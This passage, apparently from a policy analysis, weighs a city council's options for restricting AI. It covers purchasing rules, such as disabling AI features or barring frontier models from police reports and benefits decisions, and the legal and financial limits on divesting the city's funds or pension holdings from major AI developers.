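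The council could avoid most of this by choosing products instead of punishing companies. It could keep buying Microsoft's word processor but require the company to switch off the AI features, or forbid city departments to use any frontier model for police reports or decisions about benefits. A buyer is normally free to specify what it wants. Such a rule would change how the city treats its residents, though it would not hurt any developer, and staff could check whether departments followed it.

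The investment rule might have nothing to apply to. Many states restrict a city's spare cash to safe holdings such as Treasury bills and insured bank deposits, and some city workers' pensions belong to a state fund that the council does not control. The rule would matter more if the city runs its own pension fund. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are among the largest holdings in an ordinary American index fund, so leaving them out could make the fund's returns differ noticeably from the market's. Retired employees could sue if they thought the council was risking their pensions for a political cause. Baltimore won a similar case over South Africa partly because the court expected its ordinances to cost the pension funds little, and this city would need its own evidence that its rule would cost little. The sale would barely affect the developers, because other investors would buy the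 shares.
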